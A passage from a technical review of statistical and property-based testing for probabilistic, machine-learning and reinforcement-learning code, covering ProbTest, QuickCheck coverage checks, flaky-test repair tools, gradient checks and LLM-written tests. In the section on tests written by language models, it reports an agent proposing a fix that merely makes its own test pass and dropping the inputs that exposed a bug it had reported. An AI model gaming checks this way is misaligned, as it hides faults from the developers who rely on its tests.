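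The formula assumes that the runs are independent. A common mistake is to reset the random seed to the same value at the start of every run, so that the test plays the same episode 2,995 times, which counts as only one run. The bound also holds only for the starting states and conditions that the test draws from.

### ProbTest

Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, turn this calculation into a plug-in for pytest, a Python testing framework. The tester writes an ordinary unit test and supplies p and ε. The plug-in works out k and runs the test up to k times. It reports a failure at the first violation and a pass if there is none. In essence, it does this:

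```python
k = ceil(log(epsilon) / log(1 - p))
for _ in range(k):
    assert holds(program(x))
```

Christensen and colleagues derive the number of runs, k, from the coupon collector's problem, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to collect every coupon in a set. Here the two coupons are the outcomes "the rule held" and "the rule broke". The chance that k runs fail to show both is (1 − p)^k + p^k, and the second term is negligible when p is small.

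Christensen and colleagues' first case study is a skip list, a data structure that stores sorted items in layers, with coin tosses determining how high each new item goes. Every arrangement must be valid, so any invalid arrangement is a bug. With three layers, an item reaches the top with probability 1/4, so the rarest arrangement after R insertions has probability (1/4)^R. They use this as p. They planted eight bugs, two for each R from 1 to 4, and ran a suite of 26 tests with ε = 0.05. The number of runs rose from 11 for one insertion to 767 for four.

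Over 1,000 repetitions, ProbTest found two of the eight bugs 95.5% and 96.0% of the time, close to the 95% that the formula guarantees. Only one arrangement triggers each of these two bugs. ProbTest found the other six at least 99.7% of the time, presumably because more arrangements trigger them or several of the 26 tests can detect them.

The second case study tests learned policies in Gymnasium, a Python library of environments for reinforcement learning. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery board with holes in it. In Cliff Walking, it has to avoid stepping off a cliff. Instead of planting bugs, Christensen and colleagues treated too little training as the fault. They estimated each policy's true violation rate from 100,000 runs and then ran ProbTest 100 times with ε = 0.05. Some of the results were:

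| Rule | Limit p | Training episodes | Estimated violation rate | ProbTest trials that failed the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 lake: no fall within 100 steps | 0.01 | 30 | 0.016 | 100% |
| 4×4 lake: no fall within 100 steps | 0.01 | 100 | 0.000 | 0% |
| 4×4 lake: episode ends within 100 steps | 0.001 | 100 | 0.002 | 99% |
| 7×7 lake: no fall within 200 steps | 0.01 | 15,000 | 0.012 | 99% |
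| 7×7 lake: episode ends within 200 steps | 0.001 | 25,000 | 0.060 | 100% |
| Cliff: no fall within 30 steps | 0.001 | 25,000 | 0.007 | 100% |

The two lake rules have to be read together because falling into a hole also ends the episode, so the rule about ending in time would, on its own, favour an agent that falls in quickly. After 10 training episodes on the small lake, the agent fell in 53% of the time, but only 1.1% of runs broke the rule about ending in time. After 30 episodes, it fell in 1.6% of the time, but 71.5% of runs were still going after 100 steps.

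ProbTest found nearly all the policies that exceeded their limits. But every policy tested had a violation rate that either rounded to zero or was at or above the limit, so the experiments could not show how ProbTest handles a policy that breaks the rule occasionally but stays below the limit.

In the introductory example, a program starts at position 0 and takes 20 steps, each up or down with equal probability. The test asserts that the final position is below 10, with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, so it runs the program 390 times. To end at 10 or more, the program must step up at least 15 times, which happens in 21,700 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences. The true violation rate is therefore about 0.0207, about twice the limit of 0.01, and the test correctly fails 99.97% of the time.

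Elsewhere, though, the example counts only positions greater than 10 as violations, so ending at exactly 10 would be acceptable. The final position is always even, so a violation means ending at 12 or more. This happens in 0.59% of runs, so the program meets the 1% requirement. If the tester corrects the assertion to match, ProbTest will still fail the program about 90% of the time, because 390 runs at that rate usually include a violation.

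### When the requirement permits some violations

Christensen and colleagues write that a failed run means the property does not hold and the tester has found a bug. That is correct for the skip list, where no violation is acceptable, but wrong for a requirement such as "at most one violation in 1,000 runs". A policy with a violation rate of 0.0005 is at half that limit, yet it has about a 78% chance of at least one violation in 2,995 runs (1 − 0.9995^2,995). To have a 95% chance of completing those runs without a violation, a policy would need a rate of about one in 58,000, nearly sixty times lower than the limit.

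A fairer test allows a few violations. With a fixed number of runs, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, so the tester can calculate in advance how often good and bad programs will pass. The tests below all fail a program whose violation rate is at the limit of 0.001 about 95% of the time, but they differ greatly in how often they pass a program at half that limit.

| Runs | Violations allowed | Chance of failing a program with rate 0.0005 |
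|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 78% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 61% |
| 17,000 | 10 | 24% |
| 31,420 | 22 | 5% |

The last test needs more than ten times as many runs as ProbTest because ProbTest does not distinguish an acceptable violation rate from an unacceptable one. ProbTest can still be a good first check, as long as the tester treats a failure as a reason to measure the rate.

A sequential test needs fewer runs on average because it stops once the evidence is strong enough. The sequential probability ratio test divides the likelihood of the results at a higher violation rate by their likelihood at a lower one. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio starts at 1, doubles with every violation and is multiplied by about 0.9995 with every clean run. The program fails if the ratio reaches 19 and passes if it falls to 1/19, which keeps both error rates near 5%. A program with no violations passes after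 5,885 runs, while five violations in the first thousand runs are enough to fail it. On average, the test takes about 17,000 runs for a program at the lower rate and 14,000 for one at the higher rate, roughly half of the fixed-size test's 31,420.

No test works well when the true rate is very close to the limit. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) compares methods that simulate a system repeatedly to decide whether a probability is above or below a limit. Near the limit, some methods give the wrong verdict too often, some give no verdict, and the rest remain reliable but need an extremely large number of runs. A sensible specification therefore includes a range in which either verdict is acceptable, such as 0.0005 to 0.001 in the example above.

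QuickCheck has a sequential test of this kind, though its usual purpose is to check the generator. A tester can require, say, that at least 50% of the generated lists have more than one element. According to the documentation on Hackage, the archive of Haskell packages, QuickCheck normally only warns if the share is too low, because the shortfall may be bad luck. With `checkCoverage`, it keeps generating tests until there is strong enough evidence either way, and fails the property if the evidence shows that the share is too low. The source code, also on Hackage, shows that it checks after 100, 200, 400 tests and so on. Each time, it calculates a range of plausible values for the true share, which by default is wide enough to miss the true share only about once in a billion checks.

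The usual alternative is to compare the observed share with a threshold inside the test. Stevens (2021), in *Metatesting your property-based tests*, required at least 10% of his test cases to be of a certain kind. The test became flaky, meaning it sometimes passed and sometimes failed on the same code, and in one run the share was 8%. Stevens recommends changing the generator so that about half the cases are of that kind, which makes a share below 10% extremely unlikely.

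`checkCoverage` also has a tolerance, 0.9 by default. If the tester requires 50% of runs to meet a condition, the property fails when there is strong statistical evidence that the true share is below 50%, and passes when there is equally strong evidence that it is above 45%. This is reasonable for a generator but dangerous for a safety requirement. If the tester requires 99.9% of runs to be safe, the check can pass on strong evidence that only 89.9% are. A safety requirement needs a tolerance much closer to 1, which makes the check slower.

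A tester can also estimate the violation rate directly and report a margin of error. Christensen and colleagues compare ProbTest with one such method, which uses the Hoeffding bound. To estimate a probability to within δ, with an error probability of ε, this bound requires

k = ln(2/ε) / (2δ²)

The ProbTest paper says that δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05 would take more than 70,000 runs, but its own formula gives ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,445. The published figure is close to the 73,778 runs needed for δ = 0.005, so the calculation may have mistakenly used half the intended margin. With the corrected figure, ProbTest's 2,995 runs are about a sixth of what the alternative needs, not an order of magnitude fewer as the paper claims.

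The comparison is not very useful, because a margin of 0.01 is ten times the limit of 0.001. Reducing the margin to 0.0005 would take about 7.4 million runs. The Hoeffding bound requires so many runs because it has to hold for any probability, including those near 50%, where results vary most. Calculations based on the binomial distribution need fewer runs at low rates, because they account for the smaller variation there. In Christensen and colleagues' 100,000-run estimates, a rate of 0.002 has a 95% margin of only about 0.0003.

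### Statistical checks on random inputs

Property-based testing tries many inputs, and a statistical check can be wrong on each of them. Suppose a property tests 100 random inputs, and the check on each input fails correct code 5% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, so the property will almost always fail even when the code is correct.

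The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-failure rate by the number of checks. With 100 checks and an overall limit of 5%, each check may fail correct code only 0.05% of the time. The chance that at least one check fails correct code then stays at or below 5%, whether or not the checks are independent. For a check that compares an average with its expected value, the tester needs only about 2.25 times as many samples per input to still detect the same error 95% of the time.

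Even a 5% error rate is too high for a test that developers run after every change. In *Testing statistical properties*, John Hughes, one of QuickCheck's inventors, says that a test should never fail without a bug in the lifetime of the project, and suggests an error rate of one in a million or one in a billion. Developers can usually achieve this because, unlike most scientists, they can generate more data. By the same calculation as before, one in a billion takes about 5.4 times as many samples as one in twenty.

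Hughes also recommends one test with 10,000 samples over ten tests with 1,000 each, unless the other inputs need to vary. A tester can also draw a new input for every run and apply a single check to all the results. The 3/n bound then applies to the violation rate averaged over the generator's inputs, and that average can hide a fault confined to a few of them. If a policy always fails from one starting state, and the generator picks that state on average once in 10,000 draws, 2,995 runs will miss the fault about 74% of the time. A tester who suspects particular states should test them separately and correct for the extra checks.

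Random verdicts also interfere with shrinking, which keeps any smaller input that still fails. A false alarm can lead the shrinker to an input on which the system works correctly. If the test fails 5% of the time on such inputs, and the shrinker tries 50 of them, it will accept at least one about 92% of the time. A false pass stops the shrinking too early.

Hughes demonstrates the second problem with `frequency`, a QuickCheck function that picks options in proportion to their weights. He planted a bug that treats every weight above 5 as 5. The simplest failing input would be the weights 1 and 6, but QuickCheck stopped shrinking at 6 and 3 because the tolerance was 0.9. QuickCheck began with the weights 6, 4, 4 and 5, for which the bug reduces the first option's share from 31.6% to 27.8%. That is 88% of the correct value, so the check was sure to fail. With 6 and 3, the share falls from 66.7%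 to 62.5%, which is 94% of the correct value. The check may pass or fail at that level, so smaller inputs could pass by luck. When Hughes raised the tolerance to 0.99, the tests became much slower, but the failing input shrank to 1 and 6.

He also shows why the random samples themselves should not shrink. In another example, he tests whether a generator of true and false values returns "true" at least 80% of the time, when it actually does so half the time. QuickCheck shrinks the failing sample to a list of 13 falses, the shortest such list with a probability below one in a billion under the claimed rate (0.2^13 is about 0.8 billionths). The tester therefore learns only about the threshold, not the generator. Hughes's later properties hide the samples from the shrinker, so it reduces only meaningful inputs, such as the weights.

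### Flaky tests in machine-learning projects

Most machine-learning projects use simpler checks. A typical test trains a small model and asserts that its accuracy or reward exceeds a number a developer chose from experience. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, looked at 345 projects that depend on PyTorch or one of three probabilistic programming libraries. They searched bug reports and code changes for words such as "flaky" and "intermittent", and found 75 repairs of flaky tests in 20 projects. The search could find only flakiness that developers had noticed and described in such words.

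Randomness in the algorithms caused 45 of the 75 cases, and in 37 of those it came from training. Six of the 37 involved deep reinforcement learning. In one, a test trained an agent to balance the pole on the cart and asserted an average score above 20. This required almost no learning, because even an agent that pushes at random keeps the pole up for roughly 20 steps. The test was still flaky because the agent sometimes chose a random action, so the score varied and occasionally fell below 20.

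In two other cases, the code used several libraries with their own random-number generators, and the test had not seeded them consistently. Five cases came from mistakes in floating-point code, such as failing to handle a NaN (not-a-number) result. These five were real faults that only some random sequences exposed, so a developer who dismissed the failing test as flaky would have left the fault in place.

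The most common repair was to change the threshold in the assertion. Dutta and colleagues built a tool, FLASH, to find tests that need this. FLASH runs a test with different seeds and records the value that the assertion checks, until further runs no longer change the distribution of those values much. In the latest versions of the 20 projects, it found 11 flaky tests that nobody had reported. Developers confirmed ten and had not yet replied about the other when the paper appeared.

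Its successor, *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021), chooses the new threshold. The paper gives the example of a test for a sampling algorithm. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution the algorithm produced and the correct one, and requires it to be below 0.1. It failed in 17 of 500 runs on the same code. At that rate, a project with 30 such tests would get a false alarm in about two builds out of three.

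The highest gap in the recorded sample was about 0.15, but a longer series of runs might exceed that. FLEX therefore estimates the tail of the distribution by fitting a curve to the amounts by which values exceed some cut-off T. In this example the curve is exponential, so the chance that a value above T exceeds it by more than y is e^(−y/σ), where a larger σ means the tail falls off more slowly. FLEX estimated from 100 runs that the gap stays below 0.2 in 99.9% of cases, and a later check with a million samples supported this estimate. The project's developers accepted 0.2 as the new limit.

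FLEX proposed repairs for 28 of 35 flaky tests. It set a new bound from the tail estimate in 17 cases and from resampled data in two, and in nine it proposed rerunning the test after a failure. The other seven tests already had looser bounds than FLEX would have recommended. Dutta and colleagues submitted 19 repairs. Developers had accepted nine and rejected six, mostly because they preferred to solve the problem their own way.

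FLEX assumes that the current code is correct. If a fault already makes the results worse, the tool will fit the bound to the faulty results and the test will pass. Looser bounds also let new faults through. A fault that raised the gap to 0.15 in every run would have failed the old test but passes the new one. FLEX estimated that a pass rate of 99.99% would need a bound of 0.3, so each additional 0.1 makes false alarms about ten times rarer. By that pattern, Hughes's one in a billion would need a bound of 0.8. The largest possible gap is 1, so the test would catch almost nothing. Generating more samples in each run is slower, but it reduces the random variation without making the test less sensitive.

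Rerunning a failed test has a similar drawback. If correct code fails the test 5% of the time, requiring two failures in a row reduces false alarms to 0.25%. But a fault that makes the test fail half the time will then be caught only a quarter of the time.

Many developers fix the random seed instead, so that the test gives the same result every time. This helps them reproduce a failure, but the test always follows the same random sequence. If a fault appears in 1% of sequences, a fixed seed has a 99% chance of never exposing it. A new seed each night would have a 95% chance of exposing it within 299 nights. Even with a fixed seed, a harmless edit to the code can make the test fail, because drawing one more random number changes every later draw. It is better to use a new seed each time and save it with any failure. QuickCheck does this, and its `recheck` function repeats a failing test from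 the saved seed.

Slow tests are another reason to accept some flakiness. *TERA* (2021), from the same research group, presents a tool that speeds up tests by adjusting settings such as the amount of training, while keeping the estimated chance of passing above a minimum. With a minimum of 99%, it made 160 tests from 15 projects 2.23 times faster on average. Eleven tests that each pass 99% of the time would still cause a false alarm in about one build in ten. In mutation testing and replays of 12 historical build failures, the faster tests detected faults as well as the originals did. Developers can also compare mutation scores before and after loosening a tolerance.

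## Property-based tests of numerical and training code

For a given batch of data and set of weights, the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) has one correct value, apart from rounding. So does its gradient, the list of derivatives that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. Tests of this code therefore seldom need statistics, but they do need inputs the developer did not think of and an oracle to check each result.

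### Generating arrays

Almost all of this code works on arrays. An array has a shape, such as 32 × 10 for 32 examples with ten features each, and an element type, such as 32-bit floating point. Hypothesis can vary the shape, type and contents, and is designed to try awkward values. Hatfield-Dodds describes a new user whose code failed only on singular matrices, which have no inverse. A matrix of uniformly random numbers is almost never singular, but Hypothesis quickly generated one that was. Testers have to request some edge cases, such as empty arrays, because every side of a generated array has a length of at least one by default.

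The range of values should suit the element type. The exponential overflows at 710 in 64-bit arithmetic, at about 89 in 32-bit and at about 11 in 16-bit. Inputs between −50 and 50 would therefore make a naive softmax overflow in 16-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit. The tester must also decide whether infinity and NaN are valid inputs and, if they are, what the function should return for them.

Many functions take several arrays whose shapes must fit together. Matrix multiplication needs an m × n array and an n × p array, and if the generator draws every side independently from 1 to 10, nine pairs in ten will not fit. *Introducing Hypothesis GU Funcs, an Open Source Python Package for Unit Testing* (Turner, 2019) presents an extension to Hypothesis, built at Uber, that generates only arrays matching a signature the tester writes, such as `(m,n),(n,p)->(m,p)`. Hypothesis has since added its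 own support for such signatures.

### Shapes, overflow and saved models

When two arrays have different shapes, numerical libraries often stretch one to fit the other, which programmers call broadcasting. This shortens code but causes many bugs. Suppose a model's predictions for three examples are 1, 2 and 3, all correct, but the code stores them as a 3 × 1 column and the correct answers as a plain list of three. Subtracting one from the other gives a 3 × 3 grid of differences between every prediction and every answer. The mean squared error is then 1.33 instead of 0. Training can reduce it to 0.67 by moving all three predictions to 2, the average answer, which makes the model worse.

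A test can expose this fault by checking that the loss on a batch equals the average of the losses on its examples, computed one at a time. The generator must produce batches of more than one example, because a single example hides the fault. Turner's extension applies the same idea to any vectorised function. It adds extra dimensions to the inputs, up to a chosen number, and checks that the result matches an explicit loop over those dimensions. Turner reports that the developers of Pyro, a probabilistic programming library, attributed at least half of its bugs to broadcasting. His tests also rediscovered open bugs in NumPy, Python's main array library, including one in which comparing two single numbers did not return a single value.

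The usual property for catching overflow and NaN is that valid finite inputs give finite outputs within known bounds. Subtracting the largest input from every input stops softmax from overflowing, but the loss normally needs the logarithm of a probability, which can still fail. With inputs 0 and 800, the first probability is e^−800, which the computer rounds to zero, so its logarithm comes out as minus infinity instead of −800. A test that requires every log-probability to be finite and no greater than zero, for inputs between −1000 and 1000, would find this error quickly. Computing the logarithm directly as x_i − m − ln Σ e^(x_j − m), where m is the largest input, avoids it.

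A round-trip property states that saving something and loading it again must leave it unchanged. Hatfield-Dodds recommends it to anyone who will write only one property-based test. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) describes a Keras model whose accuracy fell from 100% after training to 50% after its developer saved and reloaded it, with no error message. A test comparing the model's outputs before and after reloading would have caught the bug.

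### Checking gradients

Libraries such as PyTorch derive most gradients automatically, but developers still write some by hand for speed, and automatic ones go wrong if the code accidentally disconnects part of the calculation. A finite-difference check estimates the derivative from the loss alone, by moving a weight slightly in both directions:

f′(x) ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

The step size h has to balance two errors. The formula is exact only for very small steps, and its error is about h²/6 times the third derivative of f. Rounding pulls the other way. Each value of f carries a relative error of up to u, and dividing by 2h magnifies this to as much as u·|f|/h. The sum of the two is smallest when

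h = (3u·|f| / |f‴|)^(1/3)

In 64-bit arithmetic, u is about 1.1 × 10^−16. If f and its third derivative are both around 1, the best step is about 7 × 10^−6 and the error about 2 × 10^−11. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 6 × 10^−8, so the best step is about 0.006 and the error about 0.00002. With a step of 10^−6, which works well in 64-bit arithmetic, rounding alone could throw a 32-bit estimate off by 0.06. Testers should therefore run the check in 64-bit arithmetic even if the model trains in a smaller format.

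Checking each weight separately takes two evaluations of the loss per weight. It is much cheaper to move all the weights at once in a random direction v and compare the slope with the one that the gradient predicts:

```python
@given(arrays(float, 5, elements=floats(-3, 3)),
       integers(0, 2**32 - 1))
def test_gradient(w, seed):
    v = np.random.default_rng(seed).standard_normal(5)
    v /= np.linalg.norm(v)
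    h = 1e-5
    slope = (loss(w + h*v) - loss(w - h*v)) / (2*h)
    assert abs(slope - gradient(w) @ v) < 1e-7 + 1e-5*abs(slope)
```

The tolerance is far larger than the expected error because computing a real loss involves many roundings and the loss may curve sharply. It is still strict enough to catch a missing factor of two or a forgotten division by the batch size. It would miss both if the true gradient were below about 10^−7, so the generator should keep the weights away from regions where the loss is flat.

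Some failures of this test are false alarms. The ReLU function, which many networks use, returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others, so it has a corner at zero. The finite-difference estimate of the gradient there is 0.5, while PyTorch returns 0, and neither is a mistake. Ordinary random numbers almost never hit the corner, but Hypothesis often tries zero and shrinks failing inputs towards it. The test should skip inputs within h of a corner.

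*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), a library of 18 quick checks for PyTorch models, can check gradients when there is no loss function. It multiplies the model's outputs by random numbers, adds them up and differentiates the sum. Without the random numbers, softmax outputs would always sum to one, so every gradient would be zero and the check would have nothing to compare.

A gradient check also cannot detect an error in the loss itself. The faulty loss with the 3 × 3 grid would pass, because the gradient matches the loss as coded.

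### Comparing two implementations

Differential testing runs two implementations on the same input and compares the results. The second implementation can be an older or slower version, another library, or the same function with an optimisation switched off. NumPy's `einsum`, which multiplies and sums arrays along chosen dimensions, has such a switch. Hatfield-Dodds explains that the optimised version was supposed to check whether an array had a side of length one, but instead checked whether it contained the number 1. NumPy already had a test comparing the two versions, but it filled its arrays with ones, so the wrong check gave the right answer for the array with a side of length one. Filling the arrays with random values instead exposes the bug.

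Correct implementations can also disagree, because floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, since the 1 disappears in rounding. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. The usual comparison allows a difference of

|a − b| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |b|

For a sum, however, the allowance should grow with the total size of the terms, here about 200 million, and not with the result.

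For a whole training step, nobody can work out the right tolerance by hand. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models, measure it instead. They compare the gradient g from a training framework with a reference gradient from the model's original code, run in 32-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

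They also measure how much s varies between two identical runs, and how much the reference changes when it runs in 16-bit arithmetic. A part of the model fails if s is more than four times the larger of these two noise levels. The ratio of s to the noise was at most 3.44 in runs without a known defect, and at least 4.35 in runs that had a known defect and failed. The 4.35 figure excludes defects that passed, so it does not show how many milder defects the limit misses.

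Comparing two implementations misses faults that both share. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) presents TransFuzz, which looks for silent bugs, meaning bugs that give wrong results without a crash. Eight of its nine categories of silent bugs have no general oracle. Wen and colleagues report that comparing CPU and GPU results, a popular form of differential testing, missed 30 of 31 silent bugs that TransFuzz found.

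### Tests written by language models

Thinking of properties takes time and knowledge of the code, so researchers have tried using language models to propose them. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads a module's code and documentation, proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests and runs them. If a test fails, the agent judges whether the test or the code is at fault, then either revises the test or writes a bug report.

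The agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. They considered 32% both valid and worth reporting. Their initial agreement was fairly low, which suggests that it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a bug or intended. In a second round of scoring, the model picked out 21 top reports, of which 18 were valid. The researchers reported five bugs to the packages' developers, who merged three patches.

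The whole experiment cost $5,474, or $9.93 per valid bug by Maaz and colleagues' estimate. Their estimate assumes that 56% of all reports are valid, but that rate comes from a sample of the 80% that the model scored highest. If the lowest-scored fifth contained no valid bugs, the cost would be about $12.40 per valid bug. The cost per bug worth reporting is at least $17. None of these figures includes the reviewers' time.

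One of the merged patches fixed a numerical fault in NumPy's `numpy.random.wald`, which sometimes returned negative numbers even though its distribution produces only positive ones. The cause was cancellation, in which subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error. The agent reported the fault at means of 100 million and above, but its generator could not produce smaller means, so the fault may begin lower. The agent suggested replacing negative samples with zero, which would make its own test pass but leave the samples wrong.

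Other reports relied on properties that the code does not guarantee. The agent expected a date library to return a Sunday for Easter, but one of the library's methods returns dates in the Julian calendar. The same test required Easter to fall in March or April, though Orthodox Easter can fall in May. As printed in the report, the test also catches all exceptions, including its own failed assertions, so it can never fail.

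In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including the numerical libraries JAX and PyTorch. They compared it with Proptest-AI, an older tool that shows a model the documentation of one function and never runs the resulting tests. They picked 30 of each tool's test failures at random and checked whether the program was at fault. It was at fault in 9 of the agent's failures and 4 of Proptest-AI's. Most of these failures were therefore false alarms, although with samples this small, the true share of the agent's failures that reveal a fault in the program could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

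Filtering greatly reduces false alarms. In a separate search for bugs, Naziri and colleagues had a model discard likely false alarms, then read and reproduced every candidate they reported. Developers rejected only 3 of the 180 reports. They confirmed 109, of which 65 were new and the rest duplicated others' reports. JAX and PyTorch accounted for 30 of the new bugs. Of the 180 reports, 24 described crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The rest described wrong results, which a test cannot detect without a property to check.

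These figures provide little information about tests that pass. The agent took 14% of its properties from code instead of documentation, and if that code is wrong, the property may repeat the mistake. Its final tests can also miss bugs that it reported. In one session, the agent reported a failure in a PyTorch function and then stopped generating the inputs that caused it, so a team that kept only the tests would miss the bug.

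### Bugs that still let the loss fall

Training tends to compensate for mistakes in the training code. If a gradient is somewhat wrong but points roughly downhill, the loss still falls, and the developer sees only a model that performs slightly worse than expected. In an example from *TTrace* (2025), the loss curve of a faulty run visibly differed from that of a correct run only after 4,000 steps.

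A well-documented bug of this kind occurred in gradient accumulation. When a large batch doesn't fit into memory, training software splits it into parts, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. The result should be the same as for the whole batch. In language-model training, the correct loss is the total over all tokens (the pieces of text that the model predicts) divided by the number of tokens. But Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that the company's widely used training library averaged the loss over each part and then averaged those results.

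Suppose one part has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and the other has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct loss is (20 + 90)/100 = 1.1, but the faulty code gives 1.5 because it counts each token in the short part nine times as much as one in the long part. *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) traces the first discovery of the problem to 2021, three years before the fix. Its proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that texts have the same total loss whatever their length. If the averages in the example were swapped, the faulty loss would still be 1.5, but the correct loss would be 1.9.

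The property is that splitting a batch must not change its loss:

```python
@given(lists(token_sequences(), min_size=2), data())
def test_split_keeps_loss(batch, data):
    cut = data.draw(integers(1, len(batch) - 1))
    whole = training_loss([batch])
    split = training_loss([batch[:cut], batch[cut:]])
    assert isclose(whole, split, rel_tol=1e-5)
```

The generator must produce texts of different lengths, because the fault disappears when all parts have the same number of tokens. The tester also has to switch off dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training and would make the two losses differ even if the code were correct. A comparison at the end of training is much less sensitive. Daniel and Michael found that the bug moved the final weights only three to four times as far from the full-batch result as rounding did.

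Wen and colleagues found that such faults are common when developers first train a newly released model. Across five models and three training frameworks, they found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent ones occurred in runs that passed the checks for stable training. In one, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices, but their shapes were still right because the matrices were square. The loss began at 17.08 instead of 1.48 and then fell as training repaired some of the damage. In another, the loss calculation skipped the token that ends a reply, so the model never learned when to stop.

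Storing weights in a 16-bit format caused a third fault. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000005 is lost to rounding. In the affected run, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old values. A test that checks only whether each weight matrix changed would pass, because the other 8% did change. Wen and colleagues recompute the update in higher precision and compare the results. Most of their checks use real data and published models instead of random inputs, so they found these faults mainly by using a precise property and an independent reference.

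Faster checks detect fewer kinds of bug. The library by Gwardys needs only a model and one batch, and typically takes about a second. One of its checks replaces the first example in a batch and requires the outputs for all the others to stay the same. This check found a published image model whose predictions depended on which other images were in the batch. In a trial on 191 models not used in its development, the library detected 78% of deliberately inserted bugs. But only 3 of 28 real PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow, and 3 of 18 real training errors from another collection, were of a kind it could detect. Many real faults lie in the data pipeline, the settings or the communication between machines, where a test of the model alone cannot find them.

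### How often projects use such tests

Property-based testing is still uncommon. In a 2024 JetBrains survey of more than 30,000 Python developers, 4% mentioned Hypothesis, against 53% for pytest. The survey was not specific to machine learning. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) examined the tests of 11 open-source machine-learning projects. The most common strategies included checking that bad inputs raise errors and comparing results with an expected value within a tolerance. An earlier study it cites found such tolerances in up to a quarter of all assertions in deep-learning libraries.

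Turner's explanation is that developers of machine-learning code find it hard to say what the correct output should be, so they write golden tests, which record the current output and fail if it later changes. These tests catch accidental changes but treat the recorded output as correct. A golden test of the loss under gradient accumulation, recorded before October 2024 on texts of unequal length, would have passed while the bug remained and failed when somebody fixed it.

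## Property-based tests of reinforcement-learning algorithms and environments

A faulty environment program can make a learning system look better than it is. In one published simulation of search-and-rescue drones, a drone can turn by at most 30 degrees per step, but the routine that prevents collisions can turn it by 180 degrees. Ghaffari (2024), in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, ran the simulation with nine settings and recorded a collision rate of zero in all nine. With a routine that keeps turns within the limit, drones collided in five of the nine settings. A property requiring every turn to lie between −30 and 30 degrees would have exposed the fault before anybody trained a policy.

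Ghaffari cites this case as a reason to test reinforcement-learning programs more generally. In *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023) present what they believe is the first property-based test suite for such programs. It covers temporal-difference algorithms in their simplest form, in which a table stores one Q-value for each state-action pair.

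### One learning step

Temporal-difference algorithms improve a Q-value by comparing it with a better-informed estimate from one or more steps later. One of them, SARSA, takes its name from the five things that each update uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. After the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and chooses action *a′* in the next state *s′*, the rule is:

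Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves toward the new estimate. Suppose the agent balancing the pole has a Q-value of 5 for pushing left, pushes left and receives a reward of 1. In the next state, the Q-values are 6 for left and 4 for right, and the agent chooses right. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the table entry moves halfway from 5 to 4.6 and becomes 4.8.

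Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the next state, whatever the agent does there, so the estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 and the entry becomes 5.7. Expected SARSA uses the average Q-value, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If the policy picks left 90% of the time, the average is 5.8 and the entry becomes 5.61.

If a programmer types a minus sign in front of γ, SARSA's entry becomes 1.2 instead of 4.8. The program does not crash, because 1.2 is a valid number.

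### An interpreter as the oracle

Textbooks draw each temporal-difference algorithm as a backup diagram, a column of arrows showing which steps the agent takes and which values feed into the update. Varshosaz and colleagues turned these drawings into a small language. A `sample` step runs the environment once and adds the reward. An `expectation` averages over the possible actions. Leaving out the values of α and γ, three algorithms look like this:

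- SARSA: `sample Update sample`
- two-step SARSA: `sample sample Update sample`
- expected SARSA: `sample Update expectation`

An interpreter reads such a line and carries out the update it describes. The test generates a random Q-table, state and action, runs both the interpreter and the code under test many times, and compares the resulting table entries. Compiler developers use interpreters as oracles in the same way. A tester could instead implement each algorithm's equations separately, but if the code under test also translates them directly, the test compares two copies of the same code.

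The comparison checks only whether the average difference between the two results is close to zero. In the example above, SARSA's entry becomes 5.7 if the agent chooses left next and 4.8 if it chooses right. The average is 0.9 × 5.7 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 5.61, which is also expected SARSA's result. The test would therefore accept an implementation of either algorithm as the other, although SARSA's updates vary more and may make learning slower. Varshosaz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that estimating the variance as accurately as the average takes far more computation.

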